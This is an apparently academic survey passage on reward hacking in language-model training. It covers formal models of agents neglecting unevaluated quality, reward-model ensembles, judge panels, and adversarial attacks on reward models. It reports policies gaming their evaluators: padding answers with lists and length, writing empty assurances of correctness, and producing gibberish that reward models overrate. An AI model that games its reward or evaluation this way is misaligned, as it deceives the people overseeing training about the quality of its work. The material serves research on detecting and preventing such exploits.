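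$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

steps. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. With $\delta = 0.0001$ it is 101, so planning about ten times further takes a simulator a hundred times as accurate. An exploitable model can therefore be harmless in practice if it is accurate enough for the length of the task.

### Limited effort and unmeasured quality

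*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that employees shift effort toward the tasks their employer can measure. In the paper's model, the quality of an output has $N$ dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, and the evaluator covers only $K < N$ of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort $B$ among the dimensions. Effort $e_i$ on dimension $i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$ with diminishing returns, and the designer values that quality at $w_i$ per unit.

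A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluator drives the agent's behavior, as opposed to the designer's goals, which the agent has partly absorbed. With $r_i$ for the reward that the evaluator pays on dimension $i$, the agent behaves as if the dimensions had these weights:

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluator covers dimension } i \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

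Their main proposition is that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluator misses, and that true value is lower than the same budget could have produced.

The main step of the proof compares each weight with its true value. The ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ is $1-\lambda$ for every unevaluated dimension and higher for every evaluated one. At the agent's optimum, moving a little effort from one dimension to another gains nothing, so $\tilde w_i\, g_i'(e_i)$ is the same for all dimensions. Suppose an unevaluated dimension received at least as much effort as in the best plan. Then the other unevaluated dimensions would also receive at least as much, and every evaluated dimension, with its higher ratio, would receive more. The total would exceed the budget, so every unevaluated dimension must receive less effort than in the best plan.

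Suppose two dimensions are each worth 1, the agent has an effort budget of 1, and returns are square-root. The evaluator covers only one dimension and rewards it at $r = 1$, with $\lambda = 0.5$, so the agent's weights are 1 on the covered dimension and 0.5 on the other. These returns make effort proportional to the square of the weight, so the agent puts 0.8 into the covered dimension and 0.2 into the other. True value is $\sqrt{0.8} + \sqrt{0.2} = 1.342$, while an even split would give the maximum of 1.414. The distortion is certain, but it lowers true value by only about 5 percent.

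The loss depends heavily on the numbers, as variations on the same example show. Each has one evaluated dimension.

| Dimensions | $\lambda$ | $r$ | Effort on the evaluated dimension | Best share | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 80% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 99% | 50% | 23% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 4% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 99% | 1% | 80% |

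The proposition also requires the first bit of effort on any dimension to bring a very large return, a condition that Wang and Huang treat as optional. Without it, the loss can be zero. For example, suppose returns follow $\log(1+e)$, where $e$ is effort, and the evaluated dimension is worth ten times as much as the other. The agent then puts its whole budget into the evaluated dimension, which is also the best plan.

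The last two rows of the table bear on a further claim by Wang and Huang, that reward hacking must grow steadily worse as agents gain tools. They assume that the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools, since each pair can interact in its own way. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions that the evaluator covers falls toward zero. Their proof assumes that lower coverage means more distortion, but with 100 dimensions and $r = 1$ the loss is smaller than with two. The agent undervalues 99 dimensions by the same factor, so it still trades them off correctly against one another. The loss becomes severe only if the reward for the evaluated dimension grows with the number of dimensions, which the axioms neither require nor rule out.

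### Does the result hold for any evaluator?

Wang and Huang state that the result holds for any training method or evaluator design. Within a single period, this is nearly right. An ensemble that covers more dimensions has a larger $K$, but distortion remains as long as $K < N$. They add that the proposition requires only $K < N$ and $\lambda > 0$ at any given time, so updating the evaluator is not enough to escape it.

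But the model covers only one period, and the paper leaves a model with several periods to future work. Over several periods, the loss can disappear. Suppose the evaluator in the two-dimension example covers one dimension in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, so that $K$ is always 1. An agent that rearranges all its effort every round loses 5 percent every time. If training changes the policy slowly enough to average over the rounds, both weights average 0.75, and the agent splits its effort evenly and loses nothing. Random spot checks have the same effect on an agent that has to divide its effort before it learns what the evaluator will check.

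*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger result of this kind. In its model, a robot changes the world to raise a proxy that always leaves out some of the attributes people care about, and a human can replace the proxy at regular intervals. At each update, the human names the attributes where a small change currently matters most and least. If the robot holds all other attributes constant, the process converges to the best possible state, even though every proxy is incomplete.

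The assumptions are demanding, because the human has to know how much each attribute matters at the moment and the robot has to leave unnamed attributes alone. If the robot may instead ruin an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one, switching it off immediately gives the human the best guaranteed outcome. Still, the human can avoid lasting loss even when $K < N$ at every moment, so the theorem of Wang and Huang doesn't rule out online updates as a remedy.

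They also consider the objection that a single reward model could read an entire transcript and judge it as a whole, without a list of dimensions. They answer that a score is one number and so counts as $K = 1$, however complex the reward model is. This conflicts with their own theoretical model, in which the agent already maximizes a single sum over all the evaluated dimensions. If that sum covered every dimension in proportion to its true value, the agent would divide its effort perfectly, even though the sum, like the true reward, is a single number. How well the agent divides its effort therefore depends on how many dimensions influence the score and whether they do so in the right proportions.

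A holistic judge is still likely to weight the qualities of an answer incorrectly. If raters can't tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but false one, the score will give too much weight to pleasing the user, even though accuracy also affects it. This error comes from estimation, not from the number of dimensions, and better data can reduce it.

### Agents that degrade the evaluation

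The results above assume that the evaluator's coverage is fixed, but Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will reduce it. They distinguish a "Goodhart regime", where the agent shifts effort within a fixed evaluation, from a "Campbell regime", where it spends some effort on making its outputs harder to assess. It can do this without changing the evaluator's code, since long chains of tool use and intricate reasoning may be harder to judge even if the agent isn't trying to obscure anything.

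Wang and Huang conjecture that a threshold separates the two regimes. An agent with a small budget gains most by spending all of it on productive work. As the budget grows, productive work brings diminishing returns, and at some point the agent gains more by putting extra effort into weakening the evaluation. Just above the threshold, they suggest, a more capable agent might produce worse results for the designer than a less capable one. The argument assumes that the gain from weakening the evaluation keeps growing with capability, and they have not shown in general that this switch happens only once. If they are right, a fixed evaluator would lose coverage as the agent became more capable, and a designer might have to improve it continually to maintain that coverage.

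### Three meanings of "inevitable"

In their survey, Wang and colleagues call the exploitation of a flawed proxy an "inevitable consequence" of compressed objectives, unconstrained optimization and static evaluation. "Inevitable" can mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that an error exists, that optimization will find it, or that the result will be worse than without optimization.

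Skalse and colleagues prove that errors exist, as do the geometric theorems under their own conditions, but neither result shows that training will reach one. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition of hackability counts a pair of policies even if no optimizer would ever move from one to the other. For example, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable because it doesn't reward solving climate change, but a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to come across a policy that solves it. They are more worried about simple behaviors that earn high true reward and low proxy reward. A policy may learn these early in training, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and lose them as optimization continues.

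Wang and Huang assume that optimization finds the error, since their agent divides its effort optimally for its own weights. Their proposition compares the outcome with the best possible plan, not with the agent's behavior before training. In the worked example, optimization raises the value from 1.265 to 1.342 if the agent began with a split of 0.9 to 0.1, but lowers it from 1.384 to 1.342 if the agent began with a split of 0.7 to 0.3.

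*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this comparison into its definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Reversals that leave the final policy better than the reference no longer count as hacking.

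Under some conditions, optimizing a proxy can leave the true value lower than it was at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing a fixed proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, increasing any attribute far enough must become either impossible or not worth the resulting loss in other attributes. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall very far. The second condition explains the contrast with the 5 percent loss. In the worked example, the neglected dimension can't fall below zero, so even an agent that ignores it completely loses only 29 percent.

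The size of a proxy's error also doesn't reliably predict the damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy is right everywhere except in one intermediate state, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. After each success, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Staying in the intermediate state therefore earns a higher average score, so the policy that is optimal under the proxy never goes on to the goal.

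Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to prevent such outcomes. Their baseline is a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a randomly initialized network, which is useless but mostly harmless. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $v$ set no higher than this baseline. To stay above the threshold, a fully capable agent needs a proxy that carries at least this much information about the true reward:

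$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right] \text{ bits}$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and $u$ is roughly the value of optimizing an arbitrary objective. With $v = 0.5$, $u = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A human choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices, which is a lot but feasible. Nobody has measured these quantities, but Marklund and colleagues expect the bound to be far larger for real agents, because an outcome is an entire future history and each one is extremely unlikely to be attainable.

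The theorem also assumes that knowing the true reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. This rules out generalization, which is the reason for training a reward model. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

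Marklund and colleagues prove that under weaker optimization, even a proxy with very little information can beat the baseline. This holds if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to the baseline, provided the designer picks a suitable proxy and penalty strength. Gao and colleagues observed the same pattern in their gold scores. The bound on information applies to a reward that the designer specifies once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updates to do better but have not established when those updates would avert catastrophe.

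## Combining several reward models into an ensemble

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy has errors, but they set no minimum size for those errors, so developers can still try to make them small. Developers usually build an ensemble by training several reward models on the same preference data, often changing only the random seed.

### Ways of combining scores

Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same prompt.

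| Answer | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Overrated by one model | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Overrated by all | 0.2 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The mean works if the models' errors roughly cancel. A single large overestimate can distort it, and here one puts a bad answer above the sound one. The median works if more than half of the models are about right. The minimum works if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, but it gives a good answer a low score if even one model underrates it. Subtracting the standard deviation treats disagreement as a sign of error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a multiple of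 the variance instead. None of these rules helps with the answer that all five models overrate.

Coste and colleagues write that taking the minimum score prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward. This claim is slightly too strong. Suppose the minimum score is 0.2 for an answer with a true reward of 1, and 0.4 for an answer with a true reward of 0.5. Even if no model overrates either answer, optimization moves the policy from the better answer to the worse one.

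Rules that compare scores across models also need a common zero point. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set one, so the lowest of five scores may simply come from the model with the lowest zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

Another method averages the models' weights, the numbers inside each network, to make a single reward model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) shows that this works for reward models that start from the same pretrained model. Networks trained separately from scratch usually can't be averaged.

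### Why an ensemble is still one fixed function

Once the developers have chosen the reward models and the rule for combining their scores, every answer has one combined score that stays the same throughout training, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues still applies. Adding new reward models as the policy changes would alter how answers are scored, but that is a form of online update.

Scoring each answer with a randomly drawn member of the ensemble doesn't help. Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected score, which here is the mean of all the members' scores. The policy therefore has the same target as if the scores were averaged, with more noise in training. If the members only accept or reject, the chance of acceptance is the share of members that accept, which is also a fixed function of the answer.

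*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the handful of reward models with a set of plausible ones, all sufficiently correlated with the true reward, and trains the policy to maximize its worst-case value, the lowest value any model in the set assigns it. If the set contains the true reward, the policy's true value can't fall below this worst-case value. But the set is fixed too, and the worst-case value can rise while the true value falls toward it.

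### Shared and private error

How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Let each score be the true reward plus an error $c$ that all the models share plus an error $u_j$ private to model $j$, all independent of one another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the error that remains after averaging $J$ models:

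$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

If the shared error has variance 0.25 and each private error has variance 1, a single model has an error variance of 1.25. Averaging five models reduces it to 0.45, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.25.

Optimization then selects for the error that is left. Suppose that the true reward has variance 1, that everything is normally distributed, and that best-of-n picks from 1,000 answers. On average, the selected answer has these values:

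| Models | Error variance | True reward | Shared error | Private error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.16 | 0.54 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 2.85 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0 |

A perfect evaluator would select an answer worth 3.24. Averaging the scores of five models recovers about half of what a single model loses, mostly by reducing private error. The shared error of the selected answer rises, because answers win less often through one model's private mistake and more often through quality or a mistake all five share. Scoring each answer with one of the five chosen at random would give the same result as using a single model, because the private errors would not be averaged out before selection.

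The errors here don't grow as the policy moves away from the training data, so more optimization always raises the true reward, as in the simplest case that Gao and colleagues worked out.

For errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab also bound the expected loss in quality from the selection, compared with choosing the best of the $n$ answers. The loss is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log n}$, where $v$ is the error variance if the errors are normal. With 1,000 answers, the bound is 8.3 for one model, 5.0 for five and 3.7 for an unlimited number, while the actual losses in the example are 1.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The bound is loose because it holds for any distribution of quality among the answers. It doesn't cover training in which the policy moves to answers where the errors no longer have the assumed spread.

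### What disagreement can reveal

With the same two kinds of error, the expected variance among the members' scores for an answer is

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

For the five models this is 0.8, whatever the size of the shared error. A penalty on disagreement therefore discourages answers with large private errors but has no effect on errors that all members make. Developers can still use disagreement to search for exploits of individual members, as some adversarial training methods do.

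Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can measure the shared error. If the true quality of some answers is higher by an amount $h$, and every model's error on those answers is lower by the same $h$, all the scores stay the same. Five similar high scores are therefore equally consistent with an excellent answer and with a poor one that all five models overrate.

Researchers need outside evidence about quality to tell the two apart, and that evidence has errors too. If they measure quality with one stronger judge, they can't distinguish random noise in its scores from an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside judges solve this problem if their errors are independent, but in practice the judges may barely measure the same thing. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and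 −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google examined how much error reward models inherit from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using five random seeds at each size to vary the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article.

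On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models had similar accuracy. The largest ones agreed with human choices between Reddit summaries 71.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when one model was used to select summaries. The summary that a model scored highest out of 64 received an average score of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining.

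About half of the gap between 2.88 and 2.35 therefore came from errors shared by models with the same pretraining. Averaging leaves these errors in place when the models differ only in fine-tuning, but reduces them when the models have different pretraining, because the errors are then no longer shared.

The researchers built ensembles of five members, differing either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning, and used them for best-of-n. A larger reward model with 11 billion parameters judged how often the selected answer beat an answer from the original policy. These are the win rates for the largest ensemble members, with the mean as the rule:

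| Task | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

At this size, the mean did better than the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. The more conservative rules did slightly better on summaries with smaller reward models, where the errors that individual models didn't share may have been larger.

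Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n, and overoptimization appeared. It was most common with single reward models and rarest with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, cutting the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's average score from −0.46 to −1.78 when a single model supplied the reward. When the reward was the mean of five models' scores, and those models had different pretraining, the same cut lowered the average from −0.34 to −0.82.

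The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data, as a judge. Its ratings confirmed that ensembles were better than single models but showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning.

They then read the outputs and found patterns that no kind of ensemble had prevented. In the preference data, about 8 percent of the assistant answers were lists, with similar shares among chosen and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and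 left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

### Why members agree far from their training data

Reward models extrapolate when they score answers very different from those that raters compared, and models trained on the same data with similar architectures tend to extrapolate in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near a decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training examples.

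Suppose five reward models trained on short summaries have learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every hundred extra words. Their scores for a summary with 20 extra words differ by at most 0.08. For a rambling summary with 500 extra words, the scores range from 4 to 6, which is a much wider spread, but all five are high.

The conservative rules barely help here. The minimum still rises by 0.8 points per hundred words, and the mean minus the standard deviation rises by 0.86. A penalty of half the variance grows with the square of the length, so it eventually stops the increase, but only after 5,000 extra words. This also explains how the models in the Google experiments could disagree more and more about how to rank answers during reinforcement learning, yet all still reward lists and long summaries.

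### A more favorable result

Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in the same year. They used Gao and colleagues' gold-reward method, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25 percent of the gold model's labels to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree.

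In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, neither taking the minimum of the members' scores nor penalizing their variance led to overoptimization. Taking the mean led to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong. For reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single model's by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. Going from four members to five made little difference.

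In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules alone reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01, they eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy markedly worse.

The labels probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. In the gold-reward method the gold model is right by definition, so if it has learned from people to overvalue lists, a policy that writes more lists counts as better. The flipped labels were also random and favored no particular kind of answer, while human mistakes are more systematic. Ramé and colleagues note that tired or confused raters fall back on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human choices for the Reddit summaries and assistant answers, and every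 reward model trained on such choices can learn the same bias.

The amount of optimization also differed. Coste and colleagues usually stopped reinforcement learning after 3,000 steps and compared scores along the way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty. They point out that a policy halfway through training may not yet have reached the highest score possible at its distance from the initial policy.

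Ensembles beat single models in both studies. The synthetic experiments show that an ensemble can remove most of the damage from errors that vary between fine-tuning runs, but they are poor evidence about errors that raters pass on to every reward model.

### Averaging and merging weights

Running five reward models on every answer takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute by attaching three scoring layers to one shared network. Averaging the models' weights reduces it further, because the result is a single ordinary reward model.

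Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned up to ten reward models from one pretrained model, with different data orders and settings, and averaged their weights. They explain the benefit with a simplified network in which each fine-tuning run learns a given feature with probability $p$. Averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature's contribution proportional to $p$, while averaging the weights makes it proportional to $p^2$. A quirk learned by one run in five therefore keeps 20 percent of its contribution when scores are averaged and 4 percent when weights are averaged. A feature that every run learns keeps its full contribution under both methods, even if that feature is a preference for length.

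On Reddit summaries, an AI judge preferred a policy trained with six averaged reward models to one trained with the best single model 79.4 percent of the time. The same judge had labeled the training data, so the comparison could not reveal the judge's own biases. The score from a separate, larger reward model still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise the peak score. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on length, the average probably will too. The method also excludes members with different pretraining, which made the better ensembles in the Google experiments, and it leaves no disagreement between members to measure.

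In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the diversity inside one network. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts". One expert processes every input with a fixed weight of 0.75, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token. After training on preferences, they use learned weights to merge the experts into an ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning with a model of 1.1 billion parameters, the versions that used four or six of the routed experts generally earned higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models or an average of three.

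The gold scores still declined after their peak. With six experts, the merged model's gold score reached a higher peak and then fell, while the score with the unmerged experts generally kept rising. As in other work of this kind, the comparison is weakened because the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models.

### Panels of language models

Judges from different companies ought to be more diverse than copies of one model with different seeds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how diverse they are, using nine language models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labeled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey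 sampling,

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

nine judges with that correlation $\rho$ carry as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. In the example with variances of 0.25 and 1, the correlation is only 0.2 and the limit is 5.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, their majority vote would have been right on about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

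These items were fixed, and nobody was optimizing against the panel. Afrin and Shihab added mild selection by having five evaluators choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. About 37 percent of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, and choosing by the mean score found a correct one for 10 percent. Using the minimum score, penalizing disagreement and weighting by estimated errors all did about as well as the mean. Panels of five beat single evaluators by 2.8 points on average. The model that wrote the solutions was very weak, so the test is only weak evidence about stronger selection.

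Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel under sustained optimization. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics without showing it the answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model evaluated its own solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90. As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

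The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This lets a single low score pull the result down more than an ordinary average would. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99 percent and the fourth gives it 1 percent, the combined score corresponds to 31 percent rather than 75. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had again found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly, even though the solutions were wrong.

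Giving an evaluator some correct answers worked better than adding more evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and gave it the correct answers to 10 percent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable for the whole run. With answers to only 1 percent, accuracy declined slightly.

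## Training a reward model on exploits found by an adversary

Adversarial training repeatedly repairs one reward model instead of combining several. Developers train an extra policy, the adversary, to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly. They pair each bad answer with an ordinary one, label the adversary's answer as rejected, and retrain the reward model on the enlarged dataset. Then they search for exploits in the new reward model the same way. When the search no longer finds any, they train the policy they care about.

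It is hard to tell which high-scoring answers are bad, because the true reward is unavailable and human checks are expensive. Adv-RM, the main example of adversarial training for reward models, uses a second reward model to identify them (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, 2025).

### How Adv-RM searches

The adversary starts as an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximize

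$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_1$ is the score from the target, the reward model under attack, and $R_2$ is the score from the second model. Both are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the initial policy's answers to the same prompt, and the constant $C$ is a large penalty for falling below that threshold. Bukharin and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from 8, 10 and 12, so the adversary gains far more by lowering the second model's score than by raising the target's.

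These are the rewards for four invented answers, with $\lambda = 10$, $T = 0$ and $C = 25$:

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Gibberish that only the target overrates | 1.0 | −2.0 | 21 |
| Gibberish that neither overrates | −1.0 | −2.0 | −26 |
| Flattery that both overrate | 2.0 | 2.0 | −18 |

A filter then keeps an answer only if the target scores it above the threshold and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the initial policy's answers. Each answer that passes becomes the rejected answer in a new pair, and the preferred answer is one from the initial policy that the target scores above average. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

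Nobody checks the new labels by hand, so some may be wrong. In a test, a gold reward model also ranked the adversary's answer as the worse one on 99 percent of the training prompts. When success required the answer to be far worse than usual, the rate was 93 percent. This stricter rate fell to 73 percent without the filter, to 16 percent when both reward models had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

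### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the top reward models of the time, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Four annotators judged 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced which answer. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored one answer higher and the annotators preferred the other.

| Target | Adv-RM | Ordinary overoptimization | Swapping in synonyms |
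|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The middle column shows results for a policy trained directly against the target for three times as long as it took to get the best results. Most of its answers were still decent, with quirks such as too much formatting. A search aimed at exploits therefore found far more of them than ordinary training did.

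Each target had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. Exploits of one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. Language models were unreliable judges of the attacks. Llama 405B confirmed only 24 percent of those on the 70-billion-parameter model, while the annotators confirmed 83 percent.

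### What two rounds of retraining achieved

Bukharin and colleagues retrained smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters, and after two rounds their attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary one. In the gold-reward experiments, the best policy was only slightly better than with an ordinary reward model, so the main benefit was that the gold reward declined later and less. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent.

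The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Training a reward model takes 32 GPU-hours and training a policy takes 192. The procedure's two rounds add two adversaries, which take 192 GPU-hours each, and two more reward models.

Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversary's answers are too similar to one another, so a reward model trained on too many of them overfits. A third round brought almost no gain.

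The attack failed after two rounds, but this is weak evidence that few exploits remain, because the same search produced the training data. Researchers have run the harder test on Go programs, using newly trained adversaries.

### When disagreement signals low quality

Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers from the initial policy and −0.70 on the adversary's answers, where disagreement was much larger. Strong disagreement is therefore a good sign that an answer is bad, but mild disagreement is almost no help in judging quality. Conservative ensembles subtract disagreement from every score, which only adds noise on most answers. This is a reason to use disagreement to find training examples instead.

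The search misses exploits that both models score highly. In the table of invented answers, the adversary's reward for the flattering answer is −18, much lower than for an ordinary good answer. Training therefore pushes the adversary away from shared errors, and the filter would remove any that it still produced. As a result, Adv-RM does not fix the shared errors that also limited ensembles.

One way around this is to produce answers known in advance to be bad. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) have a separate language model write a harmful request, one harmful answer and one safe answer. If the reward model scores the harmful answer too highly, the pair goes into its training data, even if every other reward model would make the same mistake. They repair the reward model first, then use it to retrain the policy on the requests that had elicited harmful answers. The separate model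 builds its requests from fixed lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics, so the method covers only the kinds of harm on those lists.

### Exploits outside readable text

Adv-RM's adversary begins as a language model that writes normal prose, which limits the outputs it tries. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by using a fixed table to replace each token in the adversary's output with another, which turns a fluent answer into nonsense before the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the adversary until the nonsense scores well. The attack needs the target's scores but no second reward model.

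They attacked an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 test. GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts averaged 17.5 points. After training, the adversary's gibberish averaged 43.8, and all 800 samples beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. With a different scrambling method, 97.6 percent did. Random token sequences averaged −3.4 points and never beat GPT-5's answers, so the reward model overrates only rare patterns of gibberish, which a guided search can find.

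Zhang and colleagues did not attack adversarially trained reward models, and they suggest adding their gibberish to the training data. A policy in ordinary RLHF writes readable text, usually under a KL penalty, and may never produce anything like these patterns. But the result shows that whether an attack fails depends heavily on where the adversary could search.

### Training on small edits

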